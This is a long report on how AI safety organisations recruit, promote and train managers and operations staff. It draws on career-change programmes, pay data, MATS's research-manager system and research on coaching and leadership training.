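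Advice didn't always help. One person with a decade in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another tried describing their career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence.

Seven professionals came to feel they couldn't keep trying. Five had started building their own projects, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. Some of these projects may be useful, but they don't fill management posts at existing organisations, and each new organisation will need operations staff too.

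Prejudice about particular careers may also be a factor. A public health worker with more than 20 years of experience said several people had told her that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety work. She replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. People made these remarks in general conversations and about particular projects, so it is unclear whether they affected any hiring decision.

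Marais became worried about AI in late 2025 and volunteered for two organisations. She interviewed users and redesigned the events page for AISafety.com, which maps the field for newcomers, and rebuilt the other organisation's whole website. She took courses, went to a conference and had two careers calls, while treating her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract, even though she had followed the standard advice closely. However, six months is not long for a career change, and web design is in less demand than senior management.

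Part of that advice was to write about AI safety in public. 80,000 Hours recommends this because several hiring managers told it they find it easier to advance candidates who have done so. Marais doubts this is a good use of an operations specialist's time. West, the hiring manager, shared her doubts and thought applicants should instead show success at the work they want to do. He made an exception for skills that are hard to demonstrate, such as recruiting, where a thoughtful article may be some of the best evidence.

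Some people do move into AI safety organisations from other fields, including two of the speakers on BlueDot Impact's 2026 panel. Joping Chai worked at the consultancy BCG X, the shopping platform Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Yordanos Asmare spent more than a decade in recruitment and operations at start-ups, investment firms and NGOs, and now leads people operations at the research lab FAR.AI. Both moved into work similar to their earlier jobs. BlueDot chose them because they had succeeded, so their examples are not evidence of how often such moves work.

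### Services for mid-career professionals

Several organisations try to give experienced people the knowledge and contacts that employers want. High Impact Professionals, which gives the clearest count of results, runs the Impact Accelerator Program, a free six-week course for mid-career and senior people interested in effective altruism. According to its *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*, 79 (22%) of the 359 participants in the first seven rounds had moved into high-impact careers by May 2026. Earlier that year the organisation had counted 76 of the same 359.

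These 79 moves span all causes and include jobs at global health charities such as Malaria Consortium. Some of the people founded charities, or companies whose profits they intend to give away. The number who became managers or operations staff at AI safety organisations must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Another 160 participants were taking "concrete actions" towards such a career, which include skilled volunteering.

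High Impact Professionals estimated that all its activities supported more than 50 career moves in 2025, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and a large group of volunteers. To its credit, in the same review it removed from earlier counts a few moves that it had included before they were complete and that never happened. It also runs a directory of more than 4,500 professionals, which about 290 organisations can search.

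The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a free four-day online bootcamp, mainly for people with at least five years' experience. The bootcamp offers help with choosing a direction, meeting experts and planning next steps, according to its web page, *Make your high-impact career pivot*. It had 137 graduates from six cohorts in its first year, according to the centre's job advert. Its first public launch drew 713 applications and the most recent one drew 1,818. Graduates have gone to GovAI and Coefficient Giving, among others, but the advert doesn't give their number, and the employers it lists include animal welfare groups and the centre itself.

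Successif specialises more in AI. It has announced that it now gives one-to-one advice mainly to people in its AI programme, while others get peer support and group coaching. Successif has reported more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, some of whom may still be looking for work. Consultants for Impact does similar work with management consultants, and also advised the two career-changers on the method of their first study.

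BlueDot Impact has run a bootcamp that addresses the dispute about context. It recruited people with strong operations experience and taught them the main ideas in AI safety, the roles of the major organisations, and how to apply this knowledge to practical operations problems. Participants gave it five stars in 86% of ratings. A better test would be whether employers judged graduates to have enough context. This could be measured, for instance, by comparing how often graduates and similar applicants who had not attended passed the first stage of a hiring round.

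80,000 Hours offers free video-call advice and introductions to people in the field. It argues that busy professionals need a way to learn the basics and meet people in a few hours instead of a few weeks. It says it has helped many mid-career people move into AI safety, but doesn't give a number.

As with the Generator Residency, these figures don't measure how many people would have moved anyway. The Centre for Effective Altruism has enough applicants to find out by choosing at random among those near the cut-off.

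One person in the spring interviews argued that experienced outsiders can pick up the knowledge quickly and mainly lack relationships. If so, an introduction to three chief executives would help more than another course. Former participants in career-change programmes also told the interviewers that many people in their groups, including some with deep experience in technology and financial operations, had decided the field was closed to them and gone elsewhere. More of these programmes will mostly produce more applicants unless employers also change how they choose among them.

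### Part-time contracts as a trial

Employers could learn more about a candidate from another field by paying them for a small piece of real work. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting and consulting are an underused, low-risk option for both sides, although such work can be hard to find at first. The contractor learns about the field and gains a reference, and the employer gets useful work even if it doesn't hire them.

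A suitable project has a clear end and requires little prior knowledge of AI safety. Another commenter on Marais's post suggested hiring an HR specialist for a short time to simplify recruitment and write a bank of test exercises, or a lawyer to review standard contracts. A small organisation with no head of people might need that work done before its next search. Candidates have to take leave or resign for a full-time trial, but they could do a project like this over several weekends if their current employer allows it.

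Side work has led to jobs in a few cases. 80,000 Hours mentions a man it hired after he built a talent database as a side project, and another whose first role, helping to run an event, led to a referral for a full-time post. Neither example involves a senior manager.

Contract work is a poor test of management ability. Writing a good staff handbook doesn't show that someone can persuade researchers to follow it or handle a dispute between two of them. An employer can learn more by giving the contractor a project that depends on other staff, such as introducing a new system for setting goals, and then asking those staff how it went. Somebody still has to brief the contractor and review the work, which is difficult for a director who is already overloaded.

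The work should be paid. Marais had heard rumours that organisations exploit people who are worried about AI, need to work for free to get noticed, and feel they should make sacrifices for the cause. Few applicants have a grant to live on while they work for free. Only three of the professionals in the second study had received a career-change grant or a paid fellowship, and one who had made the move said the grants were hard for outsiders to find and understand.

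### What senior posts pay

Public evidence on senior pay consists mostly of job adverts. These include Kairos's adverts for heads of teams and programme managers, and one from the Centre for Effective Altruism for the head of its bootcamp. The Centre offered $119,989 in the United States or £72,184 in Britain, plus a 10% pension contribution in either country. None of these posts is as senior as a COO, so the adverts don't show what an organisation with 80 staff would pay a COO.

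80,000 Hours warns people with experience of scaling organisations that they may have better-paid options elsewhere. Its advisers sometimes describe the move as an "impact sabbatical", in which someone accepts a lower salary for a few years before returning to business. Presenting the move as temporary may make the pay cut easier to accept, but employers who recruit on these terms may need to find a replacement within a few years.

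The time and risk involved in getting a job can matter as much as the salary. Suppose an operations director earns $300,000 in industry and would accept $200,000 at an AI safety organisation, a pay cut of $100,000 a year. If she first spends 300 hours on courses, applications and work tests, that time is worth $45,000 at her current rate of about $150 an hour, and she may still not be hired. A shorter hiring process with paid work tests would reduce her losses even if she were rejected, whereas a higher salary would help only if she got the job.

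## Promoting researchers and junior staff into management

An organisation that finds outsiders hard to assess can promote someone it already employs. It knows how the person works and doesn't have to explain AI safety to them. But most researchers and junior staff have never managed anyone, so they have to learn while managing colleagues who already need a good manager.

### How researchers and operations staff become managers

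Researchers often become managers gradually. A researcher might help a new colleague with an experiment, supervise an intern the next summer, and a year later have three people reporting to her because nobody else understands their work. Some researchers want to manage, while others take on a team out of duty when its leader leaves.

The organisation then loses some of her research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives an idea of how much. The typical trainee in that programme reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. At that rate, a researcher with four juniors would spend eight to 12 hours a week on them. Of the mentors, 95% said that taking one more trainee would have slowed their own projects. MATS mentors don't have to set salaries or dismiss anyone, so a manager with full responsibility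 would probably lose more time.

In operations, a junior employee gradually takes over her manager's work. She might begin with expense claims, then handle all the accounts, and later manage the person who processes the claims. Her manager can hand over one area at a time and check her decisions until they are reliably good. The organisation also loses less by promoting her, since a junior administrator is easier to replace than a senior researcher. However, she learns mainly what her manager knows. If neither of them has worked in an organisation of 80 people, they will both be guessing when theirs reaches that size.

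Organisations promote their own researchers and junior staff because they know more about them than about applicants. A director may have seen an employee calm an angry colleague or admit to a serious mistake, which a one-day trial seldom reveals. Existing staff have also shown over months or years whether they share the organisation's priorities, which matters most in jobs where they must sometimes make decisions on the director's behalf.

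Promoting someone into management doesn't add anyone to the staff. If the organisation still needs that person's old work done, it has to hire, although that post may be easier to fill than the management one. The new manager's mistakes also affect her team. If she avoids a difficult conversation for four months, a junior researcher may spend those months on a project that should have ended.

### Two careers from inside

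Malo Bourgon joined MIRI, the research institute in Berkeley, in 2012, soon after finishing a master's degree in engineering. He started in junior operations work, later became COO, and was appointed chief executive in October 2023. Nate Soares, the previous executive director, became president, and Alex Vermeer succeeded Bourgon as COO.

Bourgon had by then spent 11 years at an organisation whose detailed worldview makes it hard for newcomers to start in a senior post. An organisation that plans to double within a year can't wait 11 years for a chief executive, but someone like Bourgon could take over large parts of operations much sooner.

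Ryan Kidd's path was faster and began in research. He was one of five participants in the pilot of MATS and gave its organisers many suggestions for running it. They invited him to help with the next round, then left one after another, and he became co-executive director. In an interview published in February 2026, he told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that this was his first professional experience of managing people. He had earlier run a university effective altruism group for three or four years during his physics doctorate, and held leadership posts in the scouts. According to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he came to think he would achieve more by building infrastructure for researchers than by publishing papers.

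Kidd could learn as he went because MATS was tiny when he started and grew with him. A researcher who takes over a department of 20 doesn't get that practice. Both men also succeeded, and nobody has counted the researchers and junior staff who took similar jobs and did them badly or gave them up.

### What MATS's research managers do

MATS has the best-documented system for turning people with some research experience into managers. It trains about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advert for a *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, and gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor.

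Rocket and colleagues describe how the system began. MATS used to offer scholars optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches seldom met the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody noticed when both had the same problem. In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London tried meeting each of the mentor Ethan Perez's scholars every week to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. Perez then received a written report. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the arrangement for most scholars that winter.

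In *About my Job*, a research manager who started at the London office in early 2025 describes his routine. He met each scholar for about 30 minutes a week to go through results, plan the next experiments and prepare questions for the mentor. He spent roughly another hour per scholar reading drafts, editing notes for the mentor and helping with job or grant applications, though this varied a lot from week to week. He also tried to challenge scholars' plans, which he found harder than supporting them. He writes that too much encouragement early on can lead a scholar to run uninformative experiments.

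At an hour and a half per scholar each week, a research manager with six scholars spends nine hours a week on them directly. The rest of their time goes to mentors, events and MATS's internal projects. Some managers now probably have more than six scholars. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) describes sub-teams that each support roughly 20 to 64 scholars. If a sub-team has four research managers, each would have between five and 16 scholars, and 16 would take 24 hours a week.

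### Whom MATS hires and how they learn

MATS asks applicants for two to five years' experience in some mix of research, policy work, mentoring and managing projects or people, according to its *Research Manager* (2026). They also need to know the basic ideas about catastrophic risks from AI. Kidd told Haimes that most research managers have an academic background, and many have worked in data science, at technology start-ups or in consulting. The London manager had studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance.

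Some had tried research in AI safety first. Daniel Filan took a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career, and looked for a job where he could still spend his days talking about research. According to MATS, Avery Griffin was a scholar there before becoming a research manager, and Claire Short made the same move. These moves are close to internal promotions, but MATS usually hires people from outside for a job with limited authority over others, and later promotes some of them to manage its own staff.

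New research managers at MATS learn mostly by doing the job under supervision. They meet a senior research manager every week and can ask about situations they don't know how to handle. *About my Job* describes a weekly session in which the London team's research managers discussed difficult cases without naming the scholars. This let a manager with six scholars learn from problems that came up among 20 or 30. MATS also pays for outside training.

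A research manager who does well can go on to lead one to four others. When the London manager took this step, MATS halved the number of scholars he supported, and he spent less than half of his working time on direct research management. He missed that work, but thought some of his other work might have more impact. He then left for research management at the UK AI Security Institute, so MATS lost a manager it had just trained, but he stayed in AI safety.

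MATS requires external applicants for the senior post to have at least three years of management experience. The London manager was promoted to it within a year, helped by his decade in finance. MATS may have accepted the work it had seen him do in place of some of the required formal experience.

### How much research managers help

The main evaluation is the winter 2023–24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, which 56 scholars completed. The scholars and their mentors estimated what research management had added over the ten weeks.

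| Estimated benefit | Scholars, median | Scholars, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Extra productive hours | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Grant they would consider equally valuable | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

These estimates don't agree well. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so 10 extra hours is a gain of 2.5%, a quarter of the 10% that the typical scholar reported. Part of the difference could be real, because a scholar who drops a hopeless experiment gets more done in the same hours. But the difference also suggests that scholars were guessing.

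The guesses matter for whether the job is worth its salary. If a manager has six scholars, the mean gain of 14% adds up to 84% of one scholar's output, while the mean gain in hours adds up to only about 32%. Both totals are lower than the one implied by the later estimate of 18% per scholar, which was slightly more than one scholar's output.

The grant figures also look low next to the cost. Scholars and mentors valued research management at a combined total of about $184,000. If each manager had six scholars, that is just under $20,000 per manager, while ten weeks' pay on the 2026 salary scale in Berkeley is $25,000 to $35,000. This comparison is harsh on MATS, since most scholars were living on $4,800 a month and would have seen a small grant as generous. A better paper could also benefit AI safety by much more than the value its author placed on the meetings. Still, the survey doesn't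 clearly show that research managers are worth what they cost.

It is also unclear how much mentors could have done themselves. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would have provided better support than the research manager. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the value, and 43% said they would probably or certainly have spent the time. Research management saved the typical mentor four hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. That is too little time to supervise another scholar, though a few mentors evidently saved much more.

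Research managers seem to help most when mentors are less available. After the main programme, 36 scholars continued for four months with less attention from their mentors. MATS surveyed 16 of them at the end and 18 about five months later, and concluded that research management had been more helpful than it was in the main programme. Some junior scholars didn't know what to ask of a manager, because they had hardly worked with one before.

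No evaluation has compared scholars who had a research manager with similar scholars who didn't. With 300 fellows a year, MATS could find out more by taking those who want extra meetings with their research manager, doubling the number for a random half, and asking outside researchers to grade the resulting papers without knowing which half they came from. Studies of ordinary science offer little guidance because, according to the World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs*, people studying research funding have largely not examined what happens inside laboratories.

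### Kidd's case for amplifiers

Kidd believes the field should deliberately develop amplifiers, people who understand research but mainly help others achieve more. He told Haimes that the closest job in the technology industry is the technical programme manager, who coordinates engineers and can follow their work but doesn't write much code.

He distinguishes amplifiers from operations staff. MATS received many qualified applicants for operations jobs and hired only 2 to 3% of those who applied, which suggests that it had no shortage of candidates for those jobs. He thinks people in effective altruism spent years calling every job outside research "operations", and so failed to see that some of these jobs require technical knowledge.

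Like the hiring manager who preferred a former researcher to an MBA, Kidd thinks people pick up operations skills at work more easily than technical knowledge. This is a reason to look for amplifiers among people with technical training. But research fellowships select and train people to do research, and relatively few MATS alumni have become amplifiers. Kidd thinks the field has more programmes for founders than for amplifiers. A new programme for amplifiers would have to teach different things from a research fellowship, because amplifiers succeed by helping other people.

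Some of the evidence supports him. Of the mentors who worked with a research manager in winter 2023–24, 40% thought the manager would benefit from more research experience. Citing a conversation with Kidd, 80,000 Hours adds that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves, so few of those with the right knowledge apply to manage others.

A special programme may not be the best way to teach management. MATS's own interviewers thought in 2024 that people learn these skills best through ordinary work and that the field might not need to train amplifiers at all. Haimes said in the interview that amplifiers wait longer than researchers for feedback, and that the feedback they get is less clear. A ten-week programme would have the same problem unless participants spent it managing real people and someone checked on those people months later.

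Kidd also describes many amplifiers, including himself, as researchers who burned out or wanted more contact with people. If that is typical, research organisations already employ many future amplifiers and could find them by asking which of their researchers enjoy helping colleagues. This would cost much less than a new fellowship. Kidd leads an organisation that is staffed largely by amplifiers and well placed to train more, so he might be expected to favour the idea, but he has also hired and managed more amplifiers than almost anyone else in the field.

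### Whether the best researcher makes the best manager

Employers often promote whoever is best at the current job. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied this habit in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, named after the idea that people rise until they reach a job they do badly. They used data on sales workers at 131 firms, comparing managers' own earlier sales with their teams' later results. The best sellers were more likely to become managers, but among those promoted, people who had sold more tended to get worse results from their teams. Having worked with colleagues on shared sales was a better sign of a good manager, but firms gave it too little weight.

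This pattern can arise even if being good at sales doesn't make someone a worse manager. Suppose a firm scores its workers out of ten for selling and for handling people, and promotes everyone whose scores add up to at least 12. Someone with ten for selling needs only two for handling people, while someone with four needs eight. Among the new managers, the best salespeople will then be worse with people on average, because the firm accepted high sales scores in place of that skill.

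Goodall (2009) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*. She followed universities over time and found that their research quality improved, on average, after they appointed an accomplished scholar as their head. She also interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States about possible reasons. A respected scholar may set higher standards, for example, and find it easier to recruit other good scholars. But universities didn't choose their heads at random, and one that was already improving may have attracted better candidates.

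Goodall's result is more relevant to whether a research team's manager needs to understand research, because someone has to tell a promising failure from a pointless one, and reading sales figures doesn't require that kind of judgement. The sales study is more relevant when an organisation is choosing among several good researchers for a first management job, because a university head, unlike a first-time research manager, doesn't meet four junior researchers every week and has deputies to handle much of the administration.

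The results are compatible because the studies compare different people. The sales managers had all worked in sales, so the data can't show how a manager who knew nothing about selling would have done. Goodall compared leaders whose scholarship varied widely. Research ability could easily matter a lot up to the level where a manager can judge the team's work, and much less beyond that. If so, an organisation would do best to rule out people who can't follow the research, then choose among the rest by how much their colleagues improve with their help. Several employers told MATS in 2024 that people with a strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise, which is another reason not to promote the most original researcher automatically.

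*How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024) shows how an employer might measure a manager's contribution to a team. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers repeatedly assigned managers at random to different teams and measured how far each team did better or worse than its members' individual skills predicted. A good manager affected the result about twice as much as a good worker did. People who had volunteered to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because the volunteers overrated their own social skills. Scores on tests of reasoning and economic decision-making predicted who would manage well, while age and gender did not.

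In the laboratory experiment, people with no ambition to lead did not manage worse than others, which is mildly encouraging for researchers who take on a team out of duty. The experiment can't show whether such managers would still do well after two years in a job they never wanted. Its tasks were short, and nobody had to give a colleague a bad performance review, which Kidd calls one of the most painful parts of his work.

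A small organisation could use a rough version of the method. Two researchers who might become managers could each supervise two interns for six weeks, then swap interns. The director would ask all four interns about both supervisors and read the interns' work from before and after the swap. Four interns are far too few for a statistical result, but the director would have seen each candidate supervise different people.

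### Learning to manage on the job

A new manager's first team should probably be small. Someone with two direct reports can prepare properly for each meeting and still do some research, and their mistakes affect only two people. MATS reduces the number of scholars a research manager supports when they start managing others. Starting small is sensible, but no study in AI safety has compared new managers who started with two reports to those who started with six.

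New managers also need someone experienced to consult. The best evidence for this is indirect. In the service company that Lazear and colleagues studied, part of a good boss's effect on a worker lasted after they stopped working together, so the bosses had evidently taught them something. It is unknown whether bosses can teach management as well as they teach customer service. In many young organisations, nobody has managed for long enough to advise a new manager, who would have to find an adviser elsewhere.

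Managers find it harder to learn from the people they manage, who have reasons to keep quiet. Rocket and colleagues report that scholars sometimes hid problems from mentors who would later judge whether they could continue in the programme. An employee has even more reason to be careful with a manager who influences her salary. At MATS, a third person collects the feedback, and one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on what the scholars wanted. In a small organisation, the director or an operations manager could speak to each of a manager's reports alone after the first two months and again after six. MATS's experience shows that this can bring out problems, but not how much better managers become as a result.

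A researcher who dislikes managing, or does it badly, also needs a way to return to research. If management is the only route to a higher salary, people will take on teams they don't want and keep managing after they should have stopped. A separate pay ladder for researchers solves this by letting them earn as much as managers of similar seniority. A senior scientist with no direct reports might earn the same $180,000 as the manager of a team of five, so either could move to the other's role without a pay cut.

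Separate ladders for researchers and managers have some support from outside AI safety. Benson and colleagues found that firms relied less on sales performance when choosing managers if they already paid their salespeople generously for good results. An employer who can reward good work with pay has less need to reward it with promotion. This evidence is suggestive at most for research organisations, because the firms hadn't adopted these pay schemes at random and the value of an individual's research is much harder to measure than that of a sale.

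An experienced manager at MATS could step back from leading a team with little or no loss of pay, because in Berkeley a research manager earns $130,000 to $180,000 and a senior one up to $200,000. Managers of research have done worse elsewhere. CARDEA, a European project that surveyed people who manage and support research, found few routes to promotion, a lack of esteem and an average salary of €37,600. Most respondents do a different job from MATS's research managers, but their complaints suggest what can happen when an employer never defines the role or what it leads to.

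Equal pay doesn't protect the reputation of a researcher who moves into management. Another fellowship warns applicants in its Built In advert, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, that it will measure their success by what the fellows accomplish. After two years of such work, a researcher may have few new papers of her own and find it hard to return to research, especially at another organisation. Managers can keep one small project or do enough on their team's papers to become co-authors, as Filan did with one of his scholars. Status is harder for an employer to control. Kidd's operations staff told him that people at one AI safety office looked disappointed on hearing what the staff did. At MATS, operations staff give talks to the scholars and comment on strategy, which he thinks has earned them more respect.

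Agreeing on a trial period in advance makes it less embarrassing for a new manager to step back. A researcher could manage two people for six months, with a set date for deciding whether to continue and the same salary either way. The director also needs to know who would manage the two people if the researcher stepped back. In an organisation of eight, that may be the director, who handed them over for lack of time.

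## Coaching and management training

A researcher who has just taken over a team may have no colleague who can advise her on handling a struggling employee. Her organisation can pay for help, usually a coach or a course, without hiring anyone. Such help can only improve people who already manage, though, and managers tend to report much larger improvements than their colleagues notice.

### What happens in a session

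In one-to-one coaching, the manager brings a problem, the coach mostly asks questions, and they agree on something to try before they next meet. This suits problems caused by habits the manager hasn't examined, such as failing to delegate. One client of the business coach Parag Prasad recorded how she spent her time and found that 75% of it went on low-value tasks. She eventually set aside two uninterrupted hours a day for her most important work. Another client hadn't enforced minimum targets during new employees' probation because it felt unkind to judge them so soon, but everyone who missed them lost their job months later.

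In a peer group, leaders of different organisations compare how they handle similar problems. In *The Art of Self-Coaching for CEOs*, Batista describes a course of six 90-minute sessions for six chief executives, each with a short lecture, a long conversation in pairs and a group discussion. Such groups probably help most with things a director rarely does, such as dismissing someone, because another member may have done it recently. Other groups spend more time on how members treat people. In Leaders in Tech's *Founder Fellows Program*, founders meet in small groups over ten months to learn how their behaviour affects others.

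On a taught course, a trainer explains a method, such as how to set goals or review someone's performance, and the participants practise it. A new manager can rehearse telling an employee that a report isn't good enough while another participant plays the employee. Twenty managers can take the course together, but the trainer can't spend an hour discussing each manager's team.

An experienced executive gives more direct advice than a coach. If a nonprofit is hiring its first COO, someone who has hired several can read the job description and suggest what to test candidates on. Some programmes combine formats. For example, *Executive Coaching Program w Pete Wheelan and Justin Self*, which is open to founders and executive directors, offers office hours about problems at their organisations and a monthly meeting of chief executives.

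### The High Impact Leadership Coaching Program

The High Impact Leadership Coaching Program offered group coaching to leaders of effective altruism organisations. It was announced as a six-month trial starting in October 2023, with a two-hour online session every other week and an optional half-hour check-in in the weeks between. Prasad, who had coached more than 70 chief executives and senior directors over 16 years, was to lead it with three guest coaches. Subjects for the 12 sessions included delegation, goals, hiring, feedback and imposter syndrome. Participants were supposed to try something at work after each session and tell the group how it went.

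Participants could pay what they wanted, including nothing, but the organiser suggested £50 a session, or £600 in total. The time commitment was a larger burden than the fee, with about 30 hours of sessions and check-ins, plus the work between them. Sessions began at 10:00 UTC, which is two or three in the morning in Berkeley, where many AI safety organisations are. Two people who were interested said they couldn't make the time.

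Applicants had to be founders or senior directors, work at an organisation with at least three team members, and have the authority to make changes across the whole organisation. This limit makes sense because a director who learns to run better hiring rounds can change how everyone hires the following week. But the limit also excluded mid-level managers and people preparing for senior posts. At a nonprofit with 30 staff, only a director and perhaps a COO could apply, which left out the research leads who supervise most of the junior staff.

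The organiser planned to check whether participants used their time differently and how employees rated their management before and after the programme. This would have been much better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but no results seem to be public.

Some other programmes admit people with less authority. Glass, an executive coach, offers six one-hour sessions over 12 weeks to women who are in a leadership role or interested in moving into one. MATS pays for outside training for its research managers. New founders can get help from Catalyze Impact. Its pilot incubation programme, held in London in the winter of 2024–25, gave 11 young AI safety organisations access to mentors and advisers. Incubator mentors also have to help with funding and strategy, so they may spend little time on how a founder manages people.

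### What one group of leaders reported

The most detailed results from this community come from Tee Barnett, one of the High Impact programme's guest coaches. Between November 2021 and February 2022, he gave free one-to-one coaching to a dozen leaders of effective altruism organisations, and that spring he published their survey answers. Many of the leaders worked on global health or other causes outside AI. Most had four sessions, and the average leader received about six and a half hours of coaching in total.

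All 12 leaders thought coaching could benefit others like them. Eleven wanted to continue, ten of them in some paid arrangement, but only four were interested in paying the full price. By April 2022, six had started paid or subsidised sessions. Their spending is more convincing evidence that they liked the coaching than a high rating would be.

The leaders also estimated how much more they had accomplished in the past month because of the coaching. The median was 5% and the mean 13%, but the mean falls to under 8% without one person's answer of 75%. For someone who works 40 hours a week, a 5% gain is equivalent to two extra hours a week. If the gain were real and lasted, they would recover the time spent on the sessions in a little over three weeks.

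The median participant valued the coaching as highly as a $2,000 grant, and the mean valuation was $5,879. The trial cost about $27,000, or $2,250 per person. Barnett warns against taking the valuations literally. There was no comparison group, and participants were judging a coach they knew personally who had coached them for free.

One participant, the co-founder of a health charity, said she had changed how she dealt with colleagues, hiring and fundraising, and that this was already bringing benefits. Her colleagues could have confirmed or disputed the changes in her behaviour, but the survey didn't include them.

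### How to measure whether managers improve

Evaluators often assess training at four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. A manager who takes a course on feedback may enjoy it (reaction) and be able to explain how to criticise a draft (learning), but never apply this at work. If she does start giving clearer criticism (behaviour), her team's research may still not improve (results), perhaps because poor feedback wasn't holding it back.

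Researchers compare such outcomes using effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. Suppose staff rate managers out of ten, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the ratings of coached managers rise from 6 to 7 while those of other managers rise from 6 to 6.4, coaching has added 0.6 points, and the effect size is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

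The measured effect of leadership training depends heavily on the outcome chosen and the design of the study. *Leadership development* (Barends, Rousseau and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 studies for the CIPD, a British professional body for HR. One of these, a 2005 analysis of 58 earlier studies, found an effect of 0.82 on participants' reactions but 0.40 on their behaviour and 0.50 on results. Studies that assigned people to training at random found an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.72 for the others. Managers who sign up for a course may already be trying to improve, so the effect measured without random assignment can include progress they would have made anyway.

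### Randomised trials of coaching

*What Can We Know about the Effectiveness of Coaching?* (De Haan and Nilsson, 2023) combined 39 samples from randomised trials, with 2,528 participants in total. Some participants were managers, but others were students, teachers or doctors.

| Outcomes or participants | Samples | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
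| Participants' own reports | 27 | 0.62 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Ratings by other people | 8 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Objective measures | 8 | 0.89 | 0.25 to 1.53 |
| Leaders only | 7 | 0.54 | −0.01 to 1.09 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 39 | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.52 |

The effect of 0.29 based on other people's ratings is probably the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to pay for coaching. It is less than half the effect participants reported for themselves, but still clearly above zero. The large effect on objective measures is less reliable because one study, in which participants were coached by their own line managers, seems to have inflated it. The estimate for leaders is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

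Trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. When De Haan and Nilsson corrected for this, the overall effect fell to 0.32. The effects also varied so much between trials that, even without the correction, the expected range for a new coaching programme was −0.19 to 1.38, from a slight loss to a very large improvement.

The number of sessions made little difference overall, and four to eight seemed to be enough. But people who had more sessions reported more improvement in themselves. They may have noticed changes that nobody else saw, or wanted to believe the extra sessions were worthwhile.

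Nicolau, Candel and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics*, looked only at managers with external coaches. The 20 trials they analysed had an average effect of 0.43, or 0.27 after a correction for publication bias. The effect was 0.44 on leadership behaviour and 1.28 on mental activities such as planning how to reach a goal, though the second figure came from only 144 people. This suggests that coaching helps managers organise their own work more than it helps them lead others. But all of these outcomes were self-reported, and several of the trials also appear in De Haan and Nilsson's analysis, so the two analyses are not independent.

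Other analyses also found a positive average effect. Jones, Woods and Guillaume (2015), in *The effectiveness of workplace coaching*, found an average effect size of 0.36 across 17 studies, not all of them randomised. Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Workplace coaching*, also found benefits, but wrote that a true science of coaching does not exist yet.

### What courses change

*Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation* (Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues, 2017) is the largest analysis of management courses. Across 335 samples of employees, the effect was 0.63 on reactions, 0.73 on learning, 0.82 on behaviour at work and 0.72 on results. These effects are much larger than those in randomised trials of coaching, but that doesn't mean courses work better, because many of the course studies had weaker designs. Barends and colleagues note that the quality of the studies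 is unclear.

QIC-WD's *Leadership Training* (2021), which summarises the same analysis for child welfare agencies, reports that training raised organisational outcomes such as productivity by 25%, but outcomes for subordinates, such as their opinion of their supervisor, by only 8%. Junior managers changed their behaviour at work more than middle or senior managers did, which is a reason to train the research leads whom the High Impact programme excluded.

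Courses had larger effects when organisers found out beforehand what the managers needed to learn, let them practise, gave them feedback and spread the sessions out. Courses held at the workplace improved results more than those held elsewhere. Five half-days in the office, a week or two apart, would therefore probably be better than a two-day retreat where managers listen to talks.

A few studies asked staff or colleagues about the managers. Barends and colleagues describe one that compared 38 trained leaders at a German textile company and two accounting firms with 58 untrained ones. Three months later, staff rated the trained leaders as more inspiring and more attentive. Leaders who had started with low or middling ratings improved, while those with high ratings hardly changed.

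The study whose participants most resemble heads of research groups had less encouraging results. It followed 56 senior doctors who were responsible for training other doctors and, like senior researchers, supervised highly trained people alongside their own specialist work. They received feedback from the people around them, and some then took a leadership course. A year later, neither group's ratings had changed, though many people in the comparison group had dropped out, which weakens the result.

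Managers' ratings can fall after training. *Leadership behaviour and upward feedback* tracked managers for a year after they received feedback from their staff and attended a management skills workshop. Staff then rated their managers' behaviour lower than before. The managers may have become worse, or the exercise may have led their staff to expect more of them.

### Advice between founders

Peer groups have less research behind them than coaching or courses. In the best-known trial, Chatterji and colleagues (2019) randomly paired 100 founders of technology start-ups in India to advise each other. Some of the founders managed people formally, with regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback. Two years later, the companies they had advised had grown 28% larger than companies advised by informal managers, and were 10 percentage points less likely to have failed. Founders with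 an MBA or start-up accelerator experience did not benefit.

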